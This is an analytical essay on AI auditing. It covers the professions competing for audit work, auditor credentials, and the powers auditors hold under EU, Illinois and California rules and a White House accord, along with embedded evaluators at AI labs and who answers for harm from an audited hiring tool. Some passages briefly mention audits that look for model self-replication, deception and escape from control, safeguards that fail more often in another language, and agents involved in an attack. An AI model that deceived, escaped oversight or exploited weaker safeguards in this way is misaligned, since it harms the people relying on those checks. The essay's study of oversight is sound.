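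*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) explains how the EU's Digital Services Act encourages something similar. Each of the largest platforms must have a compliance officer, who identifies and reduces risks and also organises and supervises the audit. The platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. If the auditor recommends improving them, the conclusion is "positive with comments" rather than negative.

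Some evidence suggests that people respond to the form of an assessment as well as its content. The UK government says that the public cares as much about who provides the assurance as about how they do it. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Widder interviewed 75 technologists, including developers, researchers and activists. Some had tried, with some success, to make ethics work respectable by turning it into numbers or automating it. Colleagues often dismissed people who raised concerns based on their own experience. Widder studied ethics work in general, not audits, but an audit report full of ratios probably benefits from the same respect for numbers.

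Power's theory is hard to test because people call so many things audits. If a class of schoolchildren "audits" its lunches, that can count as evidence that auditing has spread, but it does little to explain why anyone trusts EY. The theory also doesn't easily explain audits that make people uncomfortable. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions on several points. Some employers in New York paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them, which they would have had no reason to do if the reports could only reassure people.

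### Competing for the work

Sociologists of professions look instead at who wants the work. *The system of professions* reviews the 1988 book of that name, in which Andrew Abbott describes professions as competing for jurisdiction, the right to treat a type of problem as their own. One profession may take work from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or two may reach an arrangement, as lawyers and accountants did.

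Abbott argues that professions compete mainly through abstract knowledge. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's point that any occupation can obtain licences, as beauticians have, or write a code of ethics, as estate agents have. Only a group with abstract knowledge can redefine a new problem as one it knows how to solve. Doctors did this with alcoholism and with hyperactivity in children.

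AI auditing has attracted several such groups. Accountants can apply their knowledge of evidence, sampling and independence to almost any claim. Computer scientists can turn a question about fairness into a comparison of error rates. Birhane and colleagues found law firms auditing AI through testimony, documents and legal research, and consultancies using assessment frameworks and data management plans. New specialist organisations have their own ideas about what needs auditing. Terzis and colleagues note that METR tested whether models could survive and copy themselves without human help, Apollo Research looked for deception, and the company Fiddler tested for qualities such as robustness, privacy and fairness. An online platform that had to assess its "systemic risks" could get quite different audits from these three.

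A profession can also lose work by making it too simple. Cataloguing was once a librarian's specialist skill, but after librarians reduced it to rules, it passed to lower-ranking clerical staff. Something similar could happen to New York's bias audits, in which the auditor mostly divides one selection rate by another. Auditors who want to keep their status therefore have a reason to favour laws that require audits but leave the method to their judgement.

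Terzis and colleagues describe how accountants have long protected their authority over audits. Two founders of today's big accounting firms helped to write Britain's Regulation of Railways Act of 1868. The Act required a form of bookkeeping in which their firms specialised, and they became major railway auditors. Large accounting firms have since supported many laws that require audits, but for over a century they have fiercely resisted attempts to legislate how they audit.

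Accountants don't win every contest, though. *Annexing New Audit Spaces* looks at their ventures into areas such as sustainability reports, university rankings and salary caps in professional sport. Some of the new services became a central part of auditing, while firms abandoned others or lost them to competitors. The big firms have strong reasons to keep trying. Britain's 100 largest listed companies paid their auditors 20p for other services for every £1 they paid for audits in 1992, and £3.70 in 2001. But these firms may not suit technical specialists. Partners regard technical skill as necessary but less valuable than winning clients, and a reputation for being "too technical" can keep someone from being promoted.

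Abbott's theory explains why so many groups want to audit AI and why each describes the job in its own terms. The review points out that the theory can show where professions will compete but not which will win. The theory also does little to explain why a regulator or a job applicant should believe any of these groups.

### Critics who ask for more experts

People who criticise narrow audits usually ask for broader ones. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that current approaches can be "actively harmful", because companies' internal audits easily turn into safety-washing and industry-led audits lack credibility. They propose a permanent board to set and update standards for AI audits, as similar bodies do in aviation, nuclear energy and accounting. Brundage and colleagues want such a board to include many people from outside the AI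 and auditing industries.

Other critics want different people on the audit team. Wu would add ethnographers, and Collins and Evans would bring in people who have learned from experience, with a go-between if necessary. Terzis and colleagues want regulators to look at the mix of disciplines in each team. In the most hopeful future they describe, independent research groups replace commercial auditors, but the auditors' authority still comes partly from academic credentials.

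Criticism of AI audits tends to increase the authority of experts as a group, even though technical specialists lose some of theirs, because a critic who says that an audit missed something usually has to identify somebody who could have noticed it. If the auditors overlooked how recruiters read a ranked list, for example, the obvious remedy is to add an expert on recruitment.

The critics' position is still consistent, because an audit team ought to include people who understand recruiters and data suppliers if they are part of the system. Exceptions include two proposals that would give experts a smaller role, though both still need them. Widder proposes "humble technical practices", in which people who produce a measurement state clearly what can't be learned from it, so that complaints based on experience are taken more seriously. The AI Now Institute would prohibit some systems outright,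 which would leave less to auditors' judgement.

### Somebody has to sign

A bigger team can make it harder to tell who is responsible for the verdict. Davis and colleagues found at least ten roles in the 58 publications they reviewed, including developers, domain experts, managers, policymakers, outside vendors and, in 5.2% of the publications, AI agents or robots. End users led some of the audits. Only 44.8% of the publications used the word "auditor", and most of those didn't give the auditor's position or qualifications. On average, three roles shared the auditing in each publication, which helps to explain why responsibility for the conclusions was often unclear.

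Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, so commercial audit reports may be clearer about responsibility. Still, the AI audits they reviewed differ sharply from those in aviation, where outside auditors working under American rules must complete a set course of training and everyone knows what their role is.

Laws tend to be more definite than researchers about who does an audit, because regulators need to know whom to ask. The rules for the EU's yearly platform audits require the audit firm to identify the staff who carried them out. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can demand a report from a "skilled person", whom it nominates or approves. The law therefore requires a person to report on the system even if no one can understand all of it.

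Established audit firms are well placed to take on AI audits. In 2017, the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) served 497 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500. The EU rules on conflicts of interest also suit them. During drafting, the European Commission added that the rules should not exclude firms that already audit a platform's accounts. Terzis and colleagues call this an invitation to the Big Four. They ask whether a firm would hesitate to criticise Google's or Meta's algorithms if it also earned fees from auditing the company's accounts.

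Terzis and colleagues describe three possible futures. In one, the Big Four absorb AI auditing, buying start-ups and agreeing methods with their clients. In another, start-ups win most of the work but depend on venture capital and a steady supply of clients. In the last, universities, journalists and non-profits set the standard without depending on fees from the companies they audit. Early evidence points towards the Big Four. EY and KPMG wrote all four platform audits that Solarova and colleagues read. But four audits is a small sample, and specialist firms such as Eticas still work under their own names.

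Subcontracting could make these futures harder to tell apart. A large firm can sign the audit and hire a small one to examine the algorithms. The platform must ensure that the subcontractor is independent and competent, although most of what it knows about the subcontractor comes from the large firm. The large firm also decides how much of the subcontractor's criticism reaches the final report. Financial auditors already find it hard to supervise colleagues who audit a company's foreign branches, even under the same brand, and supervising someone who tests a recommendation algorithm is likely to be harder. The firm that signs the audit may therefore know less about the system than the people listed in an annex.

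The signature also means less than many readers might assume. The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which has no firm definition but is less than a guarantee. Auditors may also leave out parts of the audit that were impossible to examine, as long as they explain why. Terzis and colleagues worry that auditors will use this exception to avoid the hardest questions about a platform's effects on society.

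Unlike the other theories, the need for a signature explains why demand for audits continues even when their quality is poor. Of the few New York employers known to have published audits two years running, almost all kept the same auditor, even though many of the city's audits contained basic errors. Changing auditors takes time and money, but these employers seem more likely to have needed a document every year than to have compared auditors and chosen the best.

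### When it makes sense to trust the expert

People can still have good reason to trust auditors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 hiring tools on the market are biased, and a competent auditor catches 160 of them but wrongly fails 80 of the 800 fair ones. Of the 760 tools that pass, 40 are biased. An employer who picks at random from the whole market has a 20% chance of getting a biased tool. Picking only from the tools that passed cuts this to about 5%, without the employer needing to understand any statistics.

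Suppose there is also a lenient auditor who passes everything. A pass from this auditor is worthless, since 20% of the tools that get one are biased, the same share as among all tools. If both auditors examine all 1,000 tools and employers can't tell whose pass is whose, 240 of the 1,760 passes go to biased tools, so a pass carries about a 14% risk of bias. Trusting a pass is still better than guessing, even though 57% of the passes come from someone who checks nothing.

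Vendors usually choose their own auditors. Raji and colleagues warn that companies can shop around when auditors' standards vary. If every vendor chose a lenient auditor, employers would learn nothing from a pass.

Trusting an expert therefore depends on being able to recognise one, and people who work in AI often don't say how they do it. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications about building machine-learning systems, all with titles that mentioned experts or non-experts. Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted. Díaz and Smith then looked for clues in each study's design, but still found no obvious definition in 29 cases. In one study, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

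When researchers defined an expert, they usually relied on a degree, a certificate or a job, and less often on years of experience. They mostly asked experts to label data, supply facts or try out a finished system. There were only four cases in which experts helped decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. A radiologist who labels 1,000 scans gives the project some credibility, but may never get to say that it is solving the wrong problem.

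The review covers people who build AI systems rather than those who audit them, and a search of titles may have missed researchers who define their terms more carefully. But many AI auditors come from the same research community. If its members can publish a study without saying what qualifies their experts, an employer reading an audit report will probably find it hard to ask what qualifies the auditors.

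### Building a profession

Credentials could help employers tell competent auditors from lenient ones. The UK government considered three ways of doing this:

| Route | What gets the approval | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual auditor | Nobody has settled which skills the profession needs |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | It can be slow and expensive, and may suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't |
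| Accreditation | A firm | There are few standards against which to assess firms |

It chose to start with individuals, and suggested that auditors could be the first specialism within a wider assurance profession. But it thought setting up a regulated profession immediately might be premature. It asked a consortium to spend the first year developing a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from companies.

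Progress has been slow. *One year on*, which the technology trade association techUK published to advertise a conference in September 2026, says work on all three is under way. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs the consortium. Britain still had no agreed skills framework for the field and no professional body to set and uphold standards.

Auditing AI is difficult partly because it requires a wide range of skills. Research for the British government with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, found that auditors must be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. All auditors need to know about risk, regulation, ethics and the sector in which the system is used. Those who audit governance also need leadership skills, while those who test models need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly train their own auditors because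 outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

International standards have moved faster, but they cover a narrower task. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and monitoring. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including auditors' skills, independence, confidentiality and procedures. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, says people sometimes wrongly assume that ISO/IEC 42006 applies to all AI audits.

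If the vendor of a ranking tool advertises a certificate under this scheme, the certificate is several steps removed from how the tool treats applicants. A national accreditation body assesses the certification firm, using ISO/IEC 42006. The firm assesses how the vendor manages its AI, using ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor's managers then oversee the people who build the tool. Everyone in this chain can do their job properly without anyone counting how many women the tool ranks in the top tenth. Power's theory fits this arrangement well, because each organisation mainly checks another's system for checking.

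Individuals can already choose from several qualifications. The UK government mentions an AI governance certificate from the IAPP (a professional body for privacy specialists), a BCS certificate in building AI ethically, and a course on AI for internal auditors. When the roadmap appeared, no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, was issuing certifications in AI assurance, and the government said the quality of existing certifications was difficult to judge.

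### What a credential can show

A credential can show that someone has studied certain subjects, passed a test or agreed to follow a code. If the issuing body can revoke it, the holder risks losing it by doing careless work. A basic exam might have screened out the New York auditors who published impact ratios above 1 or tested tools with random scores.

A credential would not have stopped auditors from combining different employers' records, because the rules allow that. It also can't show that an auditor is independent of a particular client, had access to the right records or asked the right question. The specialists who audited DNA software in American laboratories still left out the samples on which the software should not be used.

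Examiners also need correct answers to mark against, and in AI auditing there often aren't any. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that experts disagree about how to define fairness mathematically. An examiner could fairly test whether candidates understand why COMPAS satisfied one definition and not another, but marking only one definition as correct would teach the profession to take one side of a political argument.

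Credentials can also shut out useful people. Raji and colleagues cite substantial evidence that licensing reduces the supply of a service, and they expect demand for AI audits to grow. Brundage and colleagues propose several levels of accreditation with endorsements for specialists, but even the lowest level would require competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. A recruiter with 20 years' experience might fail the part on AI systems, though few people know more about how recruiters use a ranked list. The Cumbrian sheep farmers would not have qualified either. Such people could still advise an audit team, but they would have no authority over its verdict.

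Checking auditors' work after they qualify may do more good than the qualification itself. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that inspecting the auditors of listed American companies improved the quality of audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. An inspector could do something similar in AI by testing human auditors on planted faults, as researchers have done with AI auditors, and publishing each auditor's misses and false alarms. Employers would then know roughly how far to trust an auditor's pass.

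## What power does an auditor have over the company audited?

An auditor may work out exactly why a ranking tool places women low and still be unable to make the vendor fix it, or even hand over the records that would prove it. To influence a company, an auditor needs powers that expertise doesn't provide. Ideally, someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must also be able to see the system, question the staff, decide what to examine, publish the findings and get somebody to act on them.

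Governments and AI companies made many promises about these powers in 2026, but few of them bind anyone yet.

### Who has to have an audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly third-party audits of the largest companies that train frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts in January 2028 and, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. A vendor that sells only a ranking tool would almost certainly be exempt.

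California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing in September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates the state's register of auditors. Neither law requires anyone to have an audit. The text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), explicitly rules out such a requirement, and a California State Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary.

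The same month, six companies signed an agreement, also voluntary, with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

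In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of the largest platforms. The AI Act's conformity assessments for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

| Rule | Who must have an audit or assessment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines, every year | Binding |
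| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, sometimes by an outside body | Law, but these duties are postponed |
| Illinois Act | The largest frontier developers, every year | Law; audits start in January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Takes effect in January 2027; the state must set its criteria by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Law; registration becomes compulsory in January 2029 |
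| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Voluntary |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the American rules and the Digital Services Act, the audited company can choose and pay its auditor. Legislators have concentrated on the terms of this arrangement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. SB 813 allows payment at "reasonable market rates" with the same restriction.

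These rules prevent a company from paying extra for a favorable report, but they don't prevent it from hiring a different auditor next year. If an audit firm earns $1 million a year from one developer, a harsh report won't reduce its fee this year but may lose it $1 million in every later year.

AB 1405 has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors may not evaluate a system that they helped to design or operate. A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had a significant role at the auditee in the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not look for a job with the auditee until they have finished. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of the bill would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final law omits this ban, so auditors can apply to work for the company as soon as the audit is finished.

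Anthropic itself has criticised the usual arrangement. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company announced it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and said that pooled or government funding would be better. (AI companies usually call these people "evaluators", but they do an auditor's job when they examine the company against stated criteria and outsiders rely on their conclusions.) With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and somebody else could choose the auditors, so a developer could no longer punish a critical auditor by hiring a different one. Neither the American laws nor the accord creates such a fund.

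Donations could also fund auditors. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, this would pay for 120 to 240 audits at the lowest level of assurance, although METR also plans to spend the money on research. A non-profit with this much money can afford to lose a client, but it still needs the company's permission for inside access. METR also needed free use of OpenAI's models to investigate OpenAI's agents.

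Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. A big consulting firm may meet the financial condition more easily than a small one, since one audit fee matters little to it, but it may also hope to sell the client other services. As long as the audited company decides who meets these conditions, it can turn away an evaluator it expects to be difficult. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), experts raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own reviewers.

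### Seeing the system and talking to staff

The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of documents that the developer has published in redacted form. The audit provisions do not mention interviews with staff or experiments on the model, and they do not specify who decides when the auditor and developer disagree about what is necessary. They could disagree, for example, about whether the auditor needs access to a frontier model itself or only to the reports on it.

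The Digital Services Act requires a platform to give its auditor access to relevant data and premises and to answer oral or written questions. AB 1405 gives the auditor no right of access, but it requires the auditor to state any material gaps in the evidence. If a vendor shows its auditor only half the applicants' records, the audit can continue, and the report will mention the missing half. But the auditor only has to give the report to the vendor, which already knows what is missing.

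How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. METR's investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face from transcripts and interviews, but without experimenting on the main model, they could not predict what else the agents might have done. A right to documents would therefore support claims about the past much better than it would support predictions.

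Companies have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic says some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, while details of its computing resources and training are commercially sensitive. Auditors can also be attacked. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later somebody systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an auditor who held the unreleased weights of several companies' models would be a much more attractive target.

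Illinois lets a developer make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, and lets it restrict note-taking, copying and removal of documents. These restrictions protect the company, but they could make the audit worse. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare thousands of documents, and another auditor will struggle to check the work later.

The restrictions could also affect which AI tools the auditor uses. Three people can't read 1,300 long transcripts without AI, and sending confidential files to another company's model would probably break a rule against removing them. Using the auditee's own model would be easiest, but Ghanem and Al-Bander give such an audit the lowest grade for its choice of model. It might be better to run a different vendor's downloadable model on a secure computer at the auditee's offices. The auditee would keep control of its files,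 and the auditor would not have to rely on the model under investigation.

### Working inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more ambitious kind of access in an essay on 12 September. Outside evaluators would work inside frontier AI companies and check whether the companies were slowing down, as he wanted them to. According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. By mid-October, Anthropic had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with Accenture and SecureBio.

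More than 100 AI experts, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September that calls for evaluators inside every frontier AI company. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, the letter asks for them to be able to review:

- the AI systems themselves;
- any incidents of real-world harm;
- how the company trains, deploys and oversees its models;
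- how it runs its safeguards.

One of the signatories, David Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that evaluated alignment, wants evaluators to have deep access, protection from retaliation and freedom from political capture. Duvenaud says companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised the letter. Its members may well benefit if every company needs evaluators, although this doesn't make the argument for evaluators wrong.

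An evaluator with a desk at the company can ask an engineer what a strange result means, and may hear about problems that nobody has written down. This would meet Chiodo's demand for access to people. But Chiodo also warns that evaluators who join the staff for drinks on Friday nights may find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An auditor is captured when they come to see the company's interests as their own, or depend too much on its goodwill to criticise it. This can happen without a bribe. For example, the auditor may start to think that a missed safety test is understandable because they know how hard the team has been working.

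Chiodo and Edwards' prediction can't be tested yet because embedded evaluation of frontier models is too new. The same concern applies to Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits, in which auditors would spend months inside a company.

A company could replace its embedded evaluators regularly, but each new team would have to learn how the company works, which can take time. METR's investigators were still correcting a basic misunderstanding on their third visit to OpenAI. Alternatively, an embedded evaluator could gather the evidence and a colleague who has never met the staff could judge it. The colleague would be less likely to be biased by social ties, but would still depend on what the embedded evaluator chose to pass on.

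The companies have a different worry, that embedded evaluators might take secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. Both would reduce the value of the audit. An engineer is less likely to admit that a safety test was rushed when a colleague is listening. Evaluators who work for one company at a time can't easily compare its practices with its competitors', and they depend more on that company for their income. There are also few qualified evaluators to share among the companies.

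A ban on working for two companies at once is easier to justify for someone who sees training methods than for someone who only tests safeguards. A contract could apply the ban only to people who see training methods.

### Setting the scope

An Illinois auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model could be dangerous. For example, it could plan to take extra precautions only once a model can guide a beginner through every step of making a biological weapon. If the developer follows that plan, the auditor may have to report compliance, even if they think the precautions should begin much earlier.

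Two other parts of the section give an auditor more scope. In the report, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer announces that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section ought to ask whether this is true, which may require testing the model as well as reading about it. A cautious auditor could instead check only that the developer had some evidence for the claim. How auditors read the section could make a large difference to what they find.

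The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would also have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations would not normally meet this definition, and neither would a model that discriminates against job applicants. Auditors can't make such harms part of the required audit, even if they think them more likely than a catastrophe.

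SB 813 gives auditors more influence over methods. An organisation that applies for designation proposes its own measures and methods, and the state decides whether it qualifies. The state must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know about practical problems that officials could miss, but they have an interest in criteria their employers can meet.

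When an audit is voluntary, the two sides negotiate the scope, so the company can try to exclude questions that might produce unfavorable findings. For example, METR (2026) reviewed only the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. The review gave readers no outside opinion on the other risks in the report. The agreed scope of METR's later investigation at OpenAI excluded whether the company's safeguards worked.

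### Publishing the findings

Within 30 days of receiving an Illinois audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The developer decides what to redact, and the Act does not give the auditor a veto.

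State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the redactions that the Act permits. The Illinois General Assembly considered that officials might hold a full copy, because it exempted such copies from freedom of information requests, but the audit provisions don't clearly entitle officials to one. A regulator may therefore be unable to check whether a redaction was justified. California's AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish a report, so a vendor could withhold an unfavourable audit, as some New York employers have done.

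For now, publication of voluntary audits depends on contracts. In September, Anthropic's Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the private talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

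Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms still getting to know its models must let Anthropic review and approve their reports. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

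Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, at least for new firms. A right to approve a report is editorial control, even if temporary. New firms also have the least reputation to protect them in a dispute with a powerful client. Anthropic is right that newcomers make mistakes, as even METR's experienced investigators did at OpenAI. But a company can point out mistakes without being able to block the report. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft and leave the conclusions to the auditor.

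Redactions are more difficult, because the same detail can be both dangerous and important. Suppose an auditor finds that a model's safeguards stop 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon in English, but only 60% in another language. The company could reasonably object that publishing this would help attackers choose a language. But if it replaces the finding with "safeguards were less effective in some languages", readers can't tell whether the rate fell to 94% or to 60%. The auditor might instead publish the 60% and leave out the language.

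Trade secrets raise a similar problem. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that evaluating a model's risk can require information the companies consider crucial intellectual property. For example, the amount of computing power used in training may interest competitors, but it can help show whether a company has kept a promise to slow down. The companies also have a lot of money at stake, since they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

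Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, but the company may lose that protection if it shows them to an outside auditor. The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit reports can become "roadmaps for regulators" and provide evidence for lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of privilege before an audit. This is sensible advice for a client, but a company that sends its most worrying safety discussions through its lawyers could keep them from the auditor too.

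Amodei would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Chiodo's objection is too sweeping, because almost nobody would want an auditor to publish instructions for defeating a safeguard. Edwards's objection is harder to answer, because a company allowed to remove secrets is usually the best judge of what is secret but also has the strongest reason to exaggerate how much is. One remedy is to let the auditor state publicly whether the published version still supports the same conclusion as the full one. OpenAI's practice of letting evaluators disclose large cuts is a step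 towards this, but removing even a single number can matter more than removing several pages. A regulator with a clear right to read the full report could also settle disputes over what to remove.

### Getting someone to act

None of the new American laws lets an auditor stop a company from releasing a model. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor describes any material departures from the law and recommends improvements, which the Act does not expressly require the developer to adopt. But the developer must follow its own safety plan, so a departure that the auditor finds may be a violation. The state attorney general can then seek a civil penalty of up to $3 million per violation, which is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers.

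Timing also weakens the audit. Illinois requires one audit a year, and a developer may release several models in between. If it releases a dangerous model just after the auditor leaves, a year or more could pass before an auditor's findings about that model become public. The developer must publish its own assessment of the catastrophic risks by the day of release, but no auditor has to approve it first.

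An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have let approved outside organisations certify AI models and withdraw the certificate from any that fell below their requirements. The final law leaves this out, although the state can suspend or end an auditor's designation. Under AB 1405, the auditor describes measures that would address each fault, where appropriate, but the law does not require the company to take them.

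The Digital Services Act puts more pressure on the audited company. After a report that isn't fully positive, a platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures. The auditor still can't order the platform to change anything, but the platform must answer in writing to the European Commission, which can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. This arrangement comes closest to Bovens's definition of accountability.

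Auditors sometimes have influence without any legal power. After reviewing Anthropic's risk report, METR published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version of the report. METR explained how its two reviews differed and promised another update if the actual changes materially affected its opinions. Readers could therefore see how METR's opinion and Anthropic's report developed together. But a company can revise a report much more easily than it can delay a profitable model, so this example is weak evidence of what would happen if METR recommended a delay.

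The White House accord relies on the companies to review their own compliance. Each has agreed to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company is keeping its commitments, according to Stan. Directors have far more power than an outside auditor because they can question executives and may be able to replace them. But directors also have a duty to the company, and may hesitate to delay a model its investors are counting on.

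Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. A binding federal rule could also affect Illinois, which will let developers follow such a rule in place of the state's Act if it requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. A voluntary accord would not meet that condition. Until a binding rule replaces the accord, a company that hires an auditor by 31 December will have kept its promise to hire one, even if it later ignores the findings.

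## Who answers when an audited system does harm?

A system can pass an audit and still do harm. Suppose the auditor of the ranking tool tested for differences by sex and race, as New York City's rules require. Nobody tested for age, which those rules leave out. The tool learned from records of past hires, most of whom were under 40. A 58-year-old applies to 40 employers that use it. At one of them, the tool ranks her 212th, the recruiter stops reading at the 30th name, and she never hears back. Her other 39 applications go much the same way.

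By Bovens's definition, someone is accountable for this only if they have to explain what they did to her, or to a court or regulator, answer questions about it and face possible consequences. She could ask five parties:

| Who she asks | The reply | Whom it points to | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Each employer switches the tool on, sets the cut-off and decides whom to reject | The employer | Information: she cannot find out whether the tool ranked her |
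| The employer | We chose a tool that had passed an independent audit | The vendor and the auditor | Explanation: the employer does not know why she came 212th |
| The auditor | The vendor hired us to test for sex and race | The vendor | A forum: the auditor reports to the vendor and owes her no answer |
| The recruiter | I read the list from the top, as my manager told me to | The employer | Judgement: the manager asks only whether the recruiter followed the procedure |
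| The regulator | The audit met the rules, and nobody has complained | The applicant | Consequences: nobody opens a case |

Every reply could be true. The last one leaves her stuck, because she needs evidence to make a convincing complaint and the regulator won't look for evidence until somebody complains. New York City's department similarly told the State Comptroller that it would not look for violations no one had reported.

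### The vendor's answer in court

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's AI screening software discriminates against them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings of 10 November, which the court is now considering. In them, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer turns on and configures the features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject.

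More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. To belong to the group, they must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained for the case contain no ages.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most employers reject most applicants. People would report rejections from both groups even if the software lowered older applicants' chances. Comparing rejection rates by age would be much more informative, but the applicants' ages are missing.

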